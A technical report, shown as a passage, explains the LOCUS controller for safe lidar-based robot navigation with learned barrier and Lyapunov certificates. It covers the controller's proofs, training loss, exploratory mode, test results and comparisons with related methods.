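# Charles Dawson on safe perception-based hybrid control with learned certificates

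## The problem and the certificates used to solve it

In robotics, safe perception-based control means steering a machine by cameras, laser scanners or similar sensors without hitting anything. Control theory can prove that a machine stays out of danger, but the proofs usually need the machine's exact position and a description of every hazard. Neural networks can turn raw sensor data into steering commands, but without a proof of safety. *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp et al., 2022) combines the two approaches in a controller called LOCUS (Learning-enabled Observation-feedback Control Using Switching). LOCUS steers a wheeled robot using two learned functions, called certificates, one for safety and one for progress towards the goal, and it switches to a different mode of behaviour when the robot gets stuck.

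Charles Dawson completed a doctorate at MIT in 2024 under Chuchu Fan, a co-author of the LOCUS paper. His thesis, *Breaking things so you don’t have to*, is about predicting failures in autonomous systems. The LOCUS paper appeared in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters in 2022.

### The task

The robot has to reach a goal point without a collision, starting in a place it has no map of. At each time step t, the robot has a state x(t), which on a flat floor is its position and heading. It takes an action u(t), which brings it to the state x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The designer knows f. The vehicle model in the paper is the Dubins car, which moves along its heading and turns. Its inputs here are forward speed and turning rate.

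The robot's main sensor is a 2D lidar, which sends out evenly spaced laser beams in a horizontal plane. For each beam, it reports the point where the beam first meets a surface, in coordinates centred on the robot. A beam that meets nothing within the sensor's maximum range gives a reading at that range. The robot also measures the range and bearing to its goal. The paper defines a collision as any lidar return within a user-chosen margin d_c of the robot. Because this definition depends on returns rather than surfaces, a thin object between two beams would not register, so the paper has to assume there are no such objects.

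Dawson and colleagues address only this local problem. A mapping and route-planning system can supply LOCUS with a series of waypoints, but the controller also runs without such a system.

### A certificate of safety

Proving directly that a robot never collides would require checking every path it might take, for all future time. A safety certificate replaces this with a condition on one state at a time, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues, including Fan, explain in their tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). The relevant kind here is the control barrier function, or barrier function, a function h that is zero or negative where the robot is safe and zero or positive where it is unsafe. Many papers use the opposite sign. Dawson, Gao and Fan chose negative for safe in their survey of the field, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), because it makes the similarity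 to the certificates of progress described below clearer.

The right sign is not enough, since a robot can be safe now and past saving a moment later. The definition therefore includes a condition on change. For some fixed α with 0 ≤ α < 1, every state must offer at least one action for which

h(next) ≤ α · h(now).

Suppose that the robot starts with h(0) ≤ 0 and that the controller picks such an action at every step. Then h(1) ≤ α·h(0). Since α is not negative and h(0) is not positive, their product is not positive either, so h(1) ≤ 0. The same reasoning leads from any step to the next: if h(t) ≤ 0, then h(t+1) ≤ α·h(t) ≤ 0. By induction h(t) ≤ αᵗ·h(0) ≤ 0 for every t, and the robot never enters the region where h is positive. (The value zero is ambiguous, because the definition allows it on both sides. A robot that starts strictly below zero with α above zero never gets there.)

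The inequality also helps a robot that starts in the unsafe region. There h(0) is positive and the upper bound αᵗ·h(0) shrinks towards zero, which drives the robot back towards safety. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) proves both results, but the second is weaker because it guarantees only that the robot converges to the safe set in the limit, not that it arrives by any particular step.

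As an example with invented numbers, let h = d_c − d, where d is the distance to the nearest return, and take d_c = 0.2 m and α = 0.5. At a distance of 1.0 m, h is −0.8. The next h may be at most −0.4, so the next distance must be at least 0.6 m. From there the robot may go to 0.4 m, then 0.3 m, then 0.25 m. Each step can use up at most half of its remaining clearance beyond the 0.2 m margin, so the robot never reaches the margin. A larger α makes the robot more cautious. With α = 0.9, the first step could end no nearer than 0.92 m.

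Whether this simple h is a valid certificate, meaning one that meets its inequalities everywhere they are required, depends on the robot. If the robot can stop within one step and nothing around it moves, standing still satisfies the condition wherever h ≤ 0. If the robot has momentum, h may not be valid. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may be unable to avoid an obstacle that is still some distance away, because of its speed or orientation. Such a robot may still satisfy the inequality for a few steps, but before the collision it must reach a state where no action satisfies it, and the induction fails there. LOCUS starts from the distance formula and adds a learned correction.

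Even a valid discrete-time barrier function guarantees safety only at the instants when the controller acts. Wang and colleagues note that safety between adjacent steps must be considered separately in practice. LOCUS runs at ten steps per second, and at that rate a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm between checks.

### A certificate of progress

A robot that never moves will not hit a wall, so a barrier function alone does not make a useful controller. The second certificate is the control Lyapunov function, V. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and for some fixed α_V with 0 ≤ α_V < 1 every state must offer an action for which

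V(next) ≤ α_V · V(now).

If the controller always takes such an action, V(t) ≤ α_Vᵗ·V(0). This bound shrinks to zero, and V is zero only at the goal, so the robot approaches the goal. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues compare V to energy, since a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest.

The Lyapunov function V in LOCUS takes both the range and the bearing to the goal as inputs. Squared range alone would not always decrease fast enough. With α_V = 0.81, a robot 2 m from the goal would have V = 4 and need an action that brings V down to 3.24, a range of 1.8 m. If the robot is a Dubins car with the goal directly to its left, driving straight ahead increases the range, turning on the spot leaves it unchanged, and a curve short enough to fit into one time step barely reduces it. A function that also depends on bearing can decrease while the car turns.

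The two certificates can also conflict. When an obstacle stands between the robot and the goal, the actions that decrease V may violate the barrier condition. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) describes how to combine both conditions in a single optimisation problem, but that problem has no solution if no action satisfies both. According to the survey, the usual remedy is to enforce the barrier condition strictly and relax the Lyapunov condition with a penalty. The robot then stays safe but may remain in front of the obstacle indefinitely. LOCUS instead switches to an exploratory mode.

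### Position or sensor readings

Most barrier functions take the robot's state as their input. Suppose a designer computes one for a room with a chair, and someone then moves the chair two metres. The function still classifies the chair's old position as unsafe and its new position as safe. Dawson and colleagues see this as the central weakness of state-based certificates, because the whole function becomes invalid once the obstacles move. Training a neural network on states does not help, because the network in effect memorises which parts of one particular room are safe.

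An observation-space barrier function takes the lidar readings as its input. A nearest return at 0.15 m means danger in any room. The mathematics hardly changes, because within one room the reading o is a function of the state x, so h(o(x)) is an ordinary barrier function of the state and the induction argument applies unchanged. In a different room, the same h gives a different function of position that fits the obstacles there. Dawson and colleagues call the extension "in some ways" trivial and say the novelty of their work lies in how they learn the functions and switch between modes. The requirement on h is stricter, however, because a suitable action must exist in every state of every room the robot may enter.

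The earlier example shows what happens to such a function when the environment changes suddenly. The robot is 1.0 m from the nearest obstacle, with h = −0.8, when someone puts down a box 0.5 m away. This raises h to −0.3, which breaks the inequality for this step because h was allowed to be at most −0.4. But h is still negative, so the induction can restart from the new value. If the box had been put down 0.15 m away, h would have jumped to +0.05 and the robot would have been unsafe immediately, though the controller could have detected the fault. According to the paper, LOCUS can likewise tolerate a moved or added obstacle as long as the change does not flip the sign of h.

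All this assumes that the readings contain enough information to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Chauhan and Garg (2026) also define their barrier function on lidar readings in *BarrierFormer*, but they argue that a single reading is not enough, because the robot may be heading for an obstacle that is not yet in range. How much this matters depends on the sensor's range and how quickly the robot can stop or turn. *ORN-CBF* (2025) explicitly requires a field of view large enough that an obstacle appearing at its edge does not immediately make the robot unsafe. Its barrier function is still a function of the state, conditioned on the latest observation. *Dynamic Log-Gaussian Process Control Barrier Function for Safe Robotic Navigation* (2025) instead builds a barrier function of state and time from incoming lidar data while the robot drives.

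Because h is a function of readings rather than position, the controller must predict the next lidar scan to evaluate h(next), and that scan may include surfaces the robot has not seen yet. LOCUS approximates the next scan by shifting and rotating the current one.

### The earlier route: estimate the state, then control

Before LOCUS, work on safe perception-based control mostly defined certificates and controllers in terms of the state and used a learned estimator to supply an estimate of that state. The safety argument then depends on a bound on the estimator's error.

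Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, worked out such an argument for systems with known linear dynamics, with a car and its dashboard camera as the motivating case. A learned map turns each image into an estimate of part of the state, such as the car's position, and the controller treats this estimate as the output of a noisy sensor. Near a training example the error can exceed the error at that example by at most S times the distance from it, where S is a bound on how steeply the error changes. The estimates are therefore trustworthy only close to the training data, and the controller has to keep the car there. But errors in the estimates are among the things that push the car away. Let D be the deviation from the training data that would occur with perfect measurements, R₀ the largest error on the training data, and K the strength with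 which the controller turns measurement error into deviation. If K is small enough, the error never exceeds

(D + R₀) / (1 − S·K).

As S·K approaches 1 this bound grows without limit, because error and deviation feed each other.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, carried the idea over to barrier functions and to nonlinear dynamics. Their condition is in continuous time. With the sign convention used here and a linear rate γ, the ordinary version requires an action u that makes the rate of change of h at most −γ·h. The robust version evaluates both sides at the estimated state and adds a safety charge:

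rate of change of h + ε·(a + b·‖u‖) ≤ −γ·h.

Here ε bounds the estimation error, and a and b measure how quickly the terms of the condition vary with the state. The margin for this error grows with the size of the action, because a wrong state estimate also makes the predicted effect of the action wrong.

They tested this on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 labelled images to estimate its position and pitch from a fixed virtual camera. From the same starting point, a controller with the ordinary barrier condition left the safe set, while one with the robust condition, at ε = 0.2, stayed inside. The largest estimation error on the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound the controller relied on. This did no harm, but it shows a weakness in the approach, because the theorem needs a bound that holds at every point. The paper acknowledges that machine-learning analyses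 tend to use average error.

The theorem also requires the measurement to determine the state uniquely. A fixed camera that watches a Segway can plausibly meet this requirement, but a lidar on the robot cannot, because two identical corridors produce identical scans and no estimator can recover the position from one of them. Dawson and colleagues make this objection to the Segway work, which they describe as limited to "third-person" camera views, and add that such methods presuppose a known environment. The objection has less force against the dashboard-camera paper, which requires the measurement to determine only part of the state, although its guarantee still holds only in places like those in its training data. More recently, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues used the estimate-first approach in *Seeing is Believing* to obtain guarantees from camera images for nonlinear systems despite partial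 observability and sensor noise, with error bounds that vary with the state.

### What LOCUS assumes

LOCUS drops two of the earlier assumptions: that the designer knows the obstacles in advance, and that one observation reveals the whole state of the robot and its surroundings. It does not improve on the Segway work in every respect.

| | Dean and colleagues, Segway | Dawson and colleagues, LOCUS |
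|---|---|---|
| Unsafe region | Fixed in advance as a function of the state | Read from the lidar during the run |
| One observation gives | The whole state, up to a bounded error | Nearby surfaces |
| Sensor error | Allowed, up to a known bound | Not modelled |
| Dynamics | Known | Known, at least approximately |

Sensor error is the one row where LOCUS assumes more. Its lidar model has finite range and a finite number of beams, but no noise. Dawson and colleagues leave an analysis with noise to future work.

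The paper's requirements for the dynamics depend on what the robot knows about its state. If the robot has an estimate of its state, even a noisy one, the dynamics need only be controllable, which means that suitable actions can take the robot from any state to any other. If it has only the range and bearing to the goal, the dynamics must also be "approximately local", meaning that the action alone determines, at least roughly, how far the robot moves and turns in its own frame. The Dubins car meets this condition because a command to drive 10 cm forward has the same effect wherever the car is and whichever way it faces.

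The remaining assumptions are that obstacles are bounded, so that the robot can in principle find a way round them, and that there are no "hedgehog" obstacles, with spikes thinner than the gap between adjacent beams. With the 32 beams that LOCUS uses on its physical robot, that gap is about 20 cm at a distance of one metre and about 60 cm at three.

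## Building the controller, from lidar readings to steering commands

Before the robot drives, the designer trains LOCUS's barrier function and Lyapunov function in simulation. As the robot drives, an onboard program uses both functions at every time step to compare possible actions and pick one.

### The two functions

For the barrier function, Dawson and colleagues take the distance formula from the earlier example and add a learned term:

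h(o) = h_σ(e(o)) − (distance to the nearest return) + d_c.

Here o is the lidar scan, e(o) summarizes the scan in 48 numbers, and h_σ is a small neural network that turns the summary into a single number.

A lidar scan is a set of points that describes the same surroundings whatever order the points are listed in. An ordinary network would have to learn this from examples, but LOCUS builds it into the summary e(o). A network with two hidden layers of 48 units takes the coordinates of one point and returns 48 numbers. LOCUS applies this network to every point and, for each of the 48 positions in e(o), keeps the largest value that any point produced. A maximum does not depend on the order of the points, and it can be taken over any number of them. The idea came from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021). In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, they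 used networks that ignore the order and number of a robot's neighbours, and they trained a controller with 8 robots and ran it with up to 1,024.

The Lyapunov function has the same kind of structure:

V = V_ω(ρ, sin φ, cos φ) + ρ² + (1 − cos φ)/2,

where ρ is the range to the goal, φ is the bearing and V_ω is another small network. The bearing term is 0 when the robot faces the goal and 1 when it faces directly away. Going by their layer sizes, all the networks together have only about 12,000 adjustable numbers.

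Each certificate is therefore a hand-built formula with a learned correction. Even before training, h rises as an obstacle gets nearer and V falls as the robot approaches the goal. The correction is needed where the formulas alone would violate the decay conditions. If the robot is 2 m from the goal, with the goal directly to its left, the formula gives V = 4.5. Turning 0.2 radians (about 11°) towards the goal lowers V to 4.40, a drop of 2%. At a range of 10 m, the same turn lowers V by only 0.1%. Both turns would fail a Lyapunov condition with α_V = 0.81, so either the learned term must give the bearing more weight or the designer must choose an α_V much closer to 1.

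Similarly, the distance formula in h does not account for which way the car faces, although a car can only drive along its heading. The learned term takes each point's coordinates relative to the robot as input, so its value can differ between a wall ahead and a wall alongside.

Dawson and colleagues do not report a comparison without the learned term in h, so it is unclear how much that term contributes. A camera-based successor, *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions* (Tong, Dawson and Fan, 2022), uses no learned term. It uses d_c minus the nearest depth in the image, and adds a multiple of the speed for robots that have momentum.

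The correction in LOCUS can also have either sign, so the formula does not stop it from pushing h below zero when an obstacle is inside the safety margin. *ORN-CBF* prevents this by requiring the correction to be zero or positive (in the sign convention used here), so learning can only make the robot more cautious. *VertexCBF* (2026) compares this construction with networks that learn the whole function directly, and most of the results are worse for the direct networks.

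### Training

The training data come from one static simulated environment with eight randomly placed obstacles. Dawson and colleagues draw 10,000 states at random, compute the lidar scan at each one, and set aside a tenth of them for validation. They then adjust the networks over 72 passes through the data to reduce a loss, which is the average over the sampled states of

- 100 · max(0, ε + h) if the state is safe,
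- 100 · max(0, ε − h) if the state is unsafe, and
- L_g, the cost of the best action available in that state.

The first two terms push h below −ε in safe states and above ε in unsafe ones, where ε is a small margin. With ε = 0.1, a safe state with h = −0.8 adds nothing to the loss, while a safe state with h = −0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 = 5.

L_g covers the decay conditions. Each action u has a cost, roughly

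0.01 · ‖u‖ + 1 · (shortfall on the Lyapunov condition) + 1000 · (shortfall on the barrier condition),

and L_g is the lowest cost that any action achieves. If some action meets both conditions, only the small charge for effort remains. If even the best action breaks the barrier condition by 0.02, that alone adds 20, and training changes the networks to reduce it. This matches the definition of a certificate, which requires only that a suitable action exists. Many earlier methods checked the conditions for one particular control policy. Dawson and colleagues avoid committing to a single policy because they expect this to help the functions generalise.

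The loss needs all three terms. Without the unsafe term, h could be −1 everywhere, which would satisfy the barrier condition in every state, since −1 ≤ −α, but classify every collision as safe. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) points out that training on the unsafe and decay terms alone can produce a function whose safe region is tiny or even empty, so many methods add a safe term.

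The safe term requires the designer to decide which states to label safe. Labelling too few makes the robot overcautious, but no valid barrier function can fit labels that include states from which a crash is unavoidable. For a robot that can stop within one step, it is reasonable to label every state outside the margin d_c safe. Robots with momentum need more care. Chauhan and Garg label a state safe only if the next 32 steps of the recorded run are free of collisions, and they leave it unlabelled if a collision comes later in that window. The method of So, Fan and colleagues needs no safe labels, because it trains the network to predict the worst danger that a given policy will meet from each state.

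No term in the loss requires V to be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The hand-built part of V has these properties, and a further penalty on the size of h_σ and V_ω discourages large corrections. Dawson and colleagues stress in their survey that even a loss of zero would not prove the certificates valid, because the loss is computed only at the sampled states.

### Predicting the next scan

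Controllers that use barrier functions often choose an action by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. This works when the barrier condition is linear in the action. According to the survey, the condition is no longer linear when h depends on lidar readings, so LOCUS searches a finite set of candidate pairs of speed and turning rate, evaluating them in parallel. With 20 values for each input, a Dubins car has 400 candidates. A robot with six inputs would have 64 million and would need a more efficient search.

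For each candidate action, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It uses the known dynamics to calculate how far the robot would move and turn.
2. It shifts and rotates every lidar point by the opposite amount. If the robot would drive 0.1 m straight ahead, every point moves 0.1 m back towards it.
3. It does the same to the goal point, which gives the new range and bearing.
4. It computes h and V from the predicted readings and checks them against the decay conditions.

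In the earlier example, which leaves out the learned term, the nearest return is 1.0 m ahead and the next h may be at most −0.4. The controller allows a forward move of 0.1 m, which puts the return at 0.9 m and gives h = −0.7. It rejects a move of 0.5 m, which gives h = −0.3.

Because the predicted scan leaves out surfaces not yet seen, Dawson and colleagues suggest tightening both conditions by a small margin. This prediction step also doesn't work with a camera, because a camera image cannot be shifted and rotated in the same way. Tong and colleagues replace the step with a neural radiance field, a network that stores a three-dimensional scene and renders it from new viewpoints. Their controller renders the view that would follow each candidate action, then applies the same one-step check.

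Chauhan and Garg object that checking only one step ahead is not enough. One step is enough if the barrier function is valid, but a learned one may be only approximately valid, and then a robot can pass every check and still run out of allowed actions. *BarrierFormer* therefore checks the barrier condition along six predicted steps, though only during training.

### Seeking the goal and exploring

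In goal-seeking mode, LOCUS looks for the smallest action that satisfies both the barrier condition and the Lyapunov condition. In practice it minimises the same cost as in training, with weights of 0.01 for effort, 1 for progress and 1000 for safety. This penalises breaches of the two conditions but doesn't rule them out. At 10 m from the goal, a step of 0.1 m towards it lowers V by about 2, enough to outweigh a barrier breach of almost 0.002, or 2 mm. An implementer should therefore check the chosen action against the barrier condition separately. If no action satisfies that condition, the controller can detect this at once and switch to a fail-safe mode.

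Sooner or later an obstacle will make the two conditions incompatible. *BubbleCBF* (2026) shows how common this can be on a real wheeled robot exploring a cluttered space with lidar. A controller with a distance-based barrier function never collided, but it got stuck in half of its trials. (The new barrier function proposed in that paper avoided both problems.)

When LOCUS can no longer satisfy both conditions, it records the current values of the two functions, h₀ and V₀, and switches to exploratory mode. In this mode, it ignores the Lyapunov condition and picks randomly among actions that satisfy the barrier condition and keep h within a set distance ε_h of h₀. The limit on h keeps the robot at a roughly constant clearance from the obstacle. The paper's formula slightly favors faster actions, so driving at 1 m/s is about 10% more likely than standing still, other things being equal. LOCUS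 returns to goal-seeking once V falls below α_V·V₀.

Suppose a U-shaped wall stands between the robot and the goal, with its open side facing the robot. The U is 1.2 m wide on the inside, with arms 1 m long and walls 0.1 m thick. As before, d_c = 0.2 m, α = 0.5 and α_V = 0.81, and the learned terms are left out.

The robot drives straight in until it is 0.4 m from the end wall and 1.5 m from the goal, so h = −0.2 and V = 2.25. The Lyapunov condition requires V to fall to 1.82, which takes a move of at least 0.15 m, but the barrier condition allows at most 0.1 m. The robot therefore switches to exploratory mode with h₀ = −0.2 and V₀ = 2.25. If ε_h = 0.05, it must stay between 0.35 m and 0.45 m from the nearest surface. It follows the inside of the U, rounds the tip of one arm and comes back along the outside. On the way V rises to about 7, which exploratory mode allows. As the robot rounds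 the outer corner of the end wall, V drops below 1.82, and it returns to goal-seeking with a clear path ahead.

LOCUS needs only the two recorded numbers for this, not a map. The controller in *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) resolves such conflicts without suspending the Lyapunov function. At each switch, it gives the function a new target, chosen so that the two conditions are compatible.

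The paper states the barrier condition inconsistently, which matters to anyone implementing LOCUS from it. The condition is h(next) ≤ α·h(now) in the definition and in goal-seeking mode, but h(next) ≤ (1 − α)·h(now) in exploratory mode. The two versions agree only at α = 0.5. In the earlier example with α = 0.9, the first step could end no nearer than 0.92 m, but the 1 − α version would let it end as near as 0.28 m. Tong and colleagues use the α version.

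The paper also describes the weight on effort as far larger than the weight on progress, but the values it gives are 0.01 for effort and 1 for progress. The values are the sensible choice. For a robot 2 m from the goal and facing it, standing still violates the Lyapunov condition by 0.76. With the printed values, the penalty for this is 0.76, while the effort penalty for driving at 2 m/s is 0.02, so the robot moves. If the weights were swapped, the penalties would be 0.0076 for standing still and 2 for driving, and the robot would stay put.

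REALM, Fan's group at MIT, has released the code publicly as *neural clbf*, with a warning that it is research-grade and unfit for production use.

### Why the robot should eventually arrive

Dawson and colleagues prove that LOCUS reaches the goal under certain conditions. The proof first deals with each mode separately.

In goal-seeking mode, every step multiplies V by α_V or less, because the robot leaves this mode as soon as it cannot achieve that.

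The proof for exploratory mode uses an imaginary second robot that starts where the real one got stuck and follows V straight through the obstacle. It enters the region where h is greater than h₀. The boundary of this region is a closed curve around the obstacle, so if the goal is outside, the imaginary robot must come out again. It exits at a point in the band that the real robot is exploring, and by then V is at most α_V·V₀. If the random walk eventually covers the whole band, the real robot will reach that point too, unless it has already met the condition for switching back.

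Together, the two results imply that after k goal-seeking steps in total, V is at most α_Vᵏ times its starting value, because each period of exploration ends with a lower V than it began with. With α_V = 0.81, 20 goal-seeking steps bring V below 1.5% of its starting value, however much exploration happens in between.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- Both certificates must be valid, and the predicted readings must be accurate enough for the decay conditions to hold in reality.
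- The contours of h must be closed curves.
- A path to the goal must exist along which the barrier condition holds. With the plain distance formula and d_c = 0.2 m, a gap less than 0.4 m wide counts as closed, even if the robot would fit through.
- The random walk must eventually cover the whole band.

The last condition is the least well supported. Dawson and colleagues infer it from the robot's controllability, but controllability assumes that the robot can use all its actions. In exploratory mode the robot is limited to actions that keep it in the band, and they do not prove that these are enough to take it all the way round.

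The proof also has a smaller gap, because it treats a goal in the region where h exceeds h₀ as lying inside an obstacle. In the U-shaped trap, that region includes every point less than 0.4 m from the wall, although anything beyond 0.2 m is safe. The proof therefore doesn't cover a goal 0.3 m behind the wall, even though such a goal would be reachable. The robot would probably still reach it, because the band passes close by.

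Even when every condition holds, the theorem gives no upper limit on how long the robot will take. The route out of the U-shaped trap is about 3.5 m long in either direction. A robot that moved 5 cm forwards or backwards along it at random would need 70² = 4,900 steps on average, or about eight minutes at ten steps per second. A car that cannot reverse should take fewer steps, because it keeps its heading from one step to the next, but the proof gives no estimate of how many fewer.

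A controller can also get around obstacles without a random walk. The one in *Hybrid Feedback Control Design for Non-Convex Obstacle Avoidance* (Sawant, Polushin and Tayebi, 2023) switches between moving towards the target and a deterministic avoidance mode, and can run on lidar alone. They prove that the robot converges to the target past obstacles of any shape, provided a safe path exists. However, their proof is for a disc-shaped robot that can move in any direction at any moment, which a Dubins car cannot do. They also explain that such controllers need to switch because, when there are obstacles, a continuous control rule that does not change over time can at best reach the target from almost every starting point.

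## Testing it in places it was not trained on

Dawson and colleagues trained LOCUS in one simulated environment with eight obstacles, then ran it in 500 new ones with random layouts. In each, a Dubins car had 10 seconds, or 100 control decisions, to reach its goal. The car never collided, and it reached the goal in 93.2% of the runs. Dawson and colleagues attribute the misses to obstacles in front of the goal. These misses do not contradict the liveness theorem, which sets no deadline for reaching the goal.

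### The rival controllers

The strongest competing method was model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan several steps ahead, executes the first part and then plans again. This version fitted a convex region into the free space the car could sense, planned a path towards the goal inside that region and drove the first 0.1 s of it. When the car got stuck, it tried to go round the edge of the obstacle. MPC avoided collisions in 99.6% of runs and reached the goal in 90.4%.

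MPC needed 102 ms of computing time per decision, against 18 ms for LOCUS. A robot making ten decisions per second has 100 ms for each, so this MPC would have narrowly missed its deadlines on a real robot with the same computer. But the speed of MPC depends heavily on how it is written. Another MPC, which Chauhan and Garg used as a baseline for a similar car, took about 9 ms per step, though it ran on different hardware and was given the obstacles' positions.

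The other two comparison controllers were learned, and both had lower safety and goal-reaching rates than LOCUS. One was a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a controller by trial and error. It received the same inputs as LOCUS and was trained with a large reward for reaching the goal and a large penalty for collisions. When it reached the goal, it took almost twice as long as LOCUS on average.

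The PPO agent also received a small reward at every step, which the paper gives as −ρ² + (1 − cos φ)/2. The second term is largest when the car faces directly away from the goal, so the formula rewards the wrong heading. This may be a misprint. If the training code used the same formula, the PPO baseline was at a disadvantage, particularly within about a metre of the goal, where the heading term can outweigh the distance term.

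The last baseline used a state-based certificate. In the paper's example layout, it steered the car unsafely. The PPO agent stayed safe in that layout but could not get through a gap on the way to the goal.

### What 500 runs can establish

Dawson and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests for these rates. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the published percentages.

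With no collisions in 500 runs, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 0.6%. If LOCUS crashed in 0.6% of such environments, it would have about a 5% chance of no crashes in 500 runs. The bound applies only to environments generated the same way as the test set.

MPC's 99.6% corresponds to two collisions, while LOCUS had none. A difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.5), so the experiment does not show that LOCUS is safer than MPC.

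The arrival rates correspond to 466 and 452 runs. If the two sets of runs are treated as unpaired, p is about 0.11, which is also not significant at the usual 5% level. If both controllers faced the same 500 layouts, a paired test would be more appropriate, but it requires the number of layouts in which both failed, which the paper does not give. The difference would be significant if there were 20 or more such layouts, but p would stay above 0.1 if there were none.

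The defensible reading is that LOCUS did about as well as this MPC with less computation.

### The missing comparison

Dawson and colleagues included the state-based baseline to show the benefit of computing the barrier function from sensor readings. They trained it in the same way as LOCUS, but replaced the whole barrier function with a network that takes the robot's state, h(x) = h_σ(x). This removes both the lidar input and the hand-built term that measures the distance to the nearest return.

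A baseline that uses a barrier function of position could hardly succeed in a new layout, because the function still fits the old obstacles. Tong and colleagues later cited the result as evidence that observation-space barrier functions generalise much better than state-based ones. That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show how much the learning contributed.

The paper does not report a test of the same controller in the same 500 environments with h = d_c − d, the plain distance formula. Such a test would show whether the learned term was needed for the perfect safety record. The plain formula is already valid for a robot that can stop within one step among stationary obstacles, and the simulated car presumably can, because its forward speed is an input. The distance term alone might therefore have kept the car safe. The learned term might still have helped the car reach its goal,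 but the experiment does not isolate that effect either.

### On a real robot

Dawson and colleagues also ran LOCUS on a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled research robot. Its laser scanner takes one reading per degree, and the controller used 32 of them. The robot estimated the range and bearing to its goal by odometry, adding up its own movements.

The controller made ten decisions per second, but the scanner delivered only five scans per second, so every other decision relied on an old scan. If the robot is driving towards a wall at half a metre per second, a scan that is 0.1 s old shows the wall 5 cm farther away than it is. The scans also contained some noise and spurious detections, which the theory does not cover.

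The robot started in a trap formed by obstacles. It got out, avoided an object that someone threw into its path, and reached the goal. For comparison, Dawson and colleagues ran the TurtleBot's own mapping software with a standard path planner. That system stalled when the object appeared, and recovered only after turning the robot in place to rebuild its map.

This was a demonstration, and the paper gives no number of trials or success rates for either system, so how often either would fail is unknown. The supplementary video does include runs in other environments. The demonstration shows that the controller can work with slow, imperfect sensor data, and that a reactive controller need not pause to repair a map.

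### From lidar to cameras

Tong and colleagues built their camera-based controller as a safety filter. A person or another program proposes an action, and the filter predicts the next view with a neural radiance field. It changes the action only if the predicted view violates the barrier condition. The controller has no Lyapunov function and no exploratory mode.

They tested it in a simulation of one indoor room. The robot started about 2.5 m from a wall, with a command to drive straight at it at 1 m/s, or 0.1 m per step. For first-order motion, where the command sets the velocity directly, the barrier function was the plain distance formula with a margin of d_c = 0.1 m and α = 0.5. Each step may use at most half of the clearance beyond the margin, so the filter should begin to intervene when the wall is less than 0.3 m away. It actually began at about 0.25 m and brought the robot to a smooth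 stop. When they changed the margin to 0.5 m and 0.9 m, the closest approach changed to match.

This is the closest available test of the distance formula without a learned term, and the formula worked. But five runs towards one wall are little evidence of how it would perform in clutter, and no evidence of how it would perform in new rooms.

Rendering is also slow. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, the filter took 0.01 s when the proposed action was safe. When it was not, checking a batch of ten alternatives took 0.095 s, almost all of the 0.1 s available at 10 Hz. LOCUS can compare hundreds of candidates because moving lidar points takes much less computation than rendering. The camera method also depends on the quality of the scene model, which the robot updates as it drives. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores errors in that model.

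### Robots that cannot stop at once

The case for a learned correction is stronger when a robot cannot stop within one step. *ORN-CBF* tests two such robots, a quadcopter with limited acceleration and a ground robot that always drives at 1 m/s and turns by at most 0.5 radians per second. The ground robot's tightest turn therefore has a radius of 2 m. If it is heading straight for a long wall 1 m away, it cannot avoid crashing, but the plain distance formula still classifies the state as safe.

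The network learns how much to subtract from the measured distance to account for these limits. Its training targets come from reachability analysis, a numerical method that computes whether, from each state, any sequence of actions can still avoid the obstacles.

The researchers trained the quadcopter's barrier function among simulated cylinders with a radius of 0.5 m, then tested whether it generalised to cylinders with radii from 0.2 m to 1.0 m. The underlying controller flew straight for the goal and ignored obstacles, so all avoidance came from the safety filter. Each entry below, taken from Derajić's dissertation, is the share of 200 runs in which the quadcopter reached its goal safely.

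| Barrier function | Cylinder size used in training | New sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance plus learned correction (ORN-CBF) | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Learned as a whole, without the distance term | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Distance-based, tuned by hand | 58.5% | 45.0% |

When the obstacles changed size, ORN-CBF succeeded in two fewer runs out of 200, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The hand-tuned barrier function succeeded in 27 fewer. Derajić suggests that its fixed settings would need retuning for obstacles of a different size, whereas the learned function adapts to each new observation. He cautions that the experiment does not separate the benefit of learning from the effect of how the hand-tuned function was set up.

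These results supply much of what is missing for LOCUS, though for a different robot. Learning made a large difference compared with a hand-designed function of distance and speed. The distance term made little difference to the success rate, but it guarantees that the function never classifies an observed obstacle as safe, because the correction can only add caution. The network alone cannot guarantee this.

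The researchers then tested the ground robot's barrier function on real hardware without further training. With ORN-CBF filtering a simple MPC planner, the robot succeeded in all ten random obstacle layouts. The same planner without the filter succeeded in two, and the best unfiltered planner in seven. With only ten runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, by a calculation like the one above, and the difference between ten successes and seven is not significant (p = 0.21). The barrier value sometimes crossed slightly to the unsafe side, but a built-in buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions.

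*ORN-CBF* does not include a comparison with LOCUS, which it calls "not directly applicable" because LOCUS takes raw lidar points as input, while ORN-CBF uses a local grid map of occupied space. The two methods' success rates are also not comparable, because they come from different robots and tasks.

### Larger and denser scenes

Chauhan and Garg kept the lidar input, with 32 beams as on the TurtleBot, and varied the surroundings more systematically. They trained BarrierFormer in a square 4 units on a side, with eight obstacles. In their version of the Dubins car, the controller sets the acceleration, so the car has momentum. Its lidar reaches only 0.5 units.

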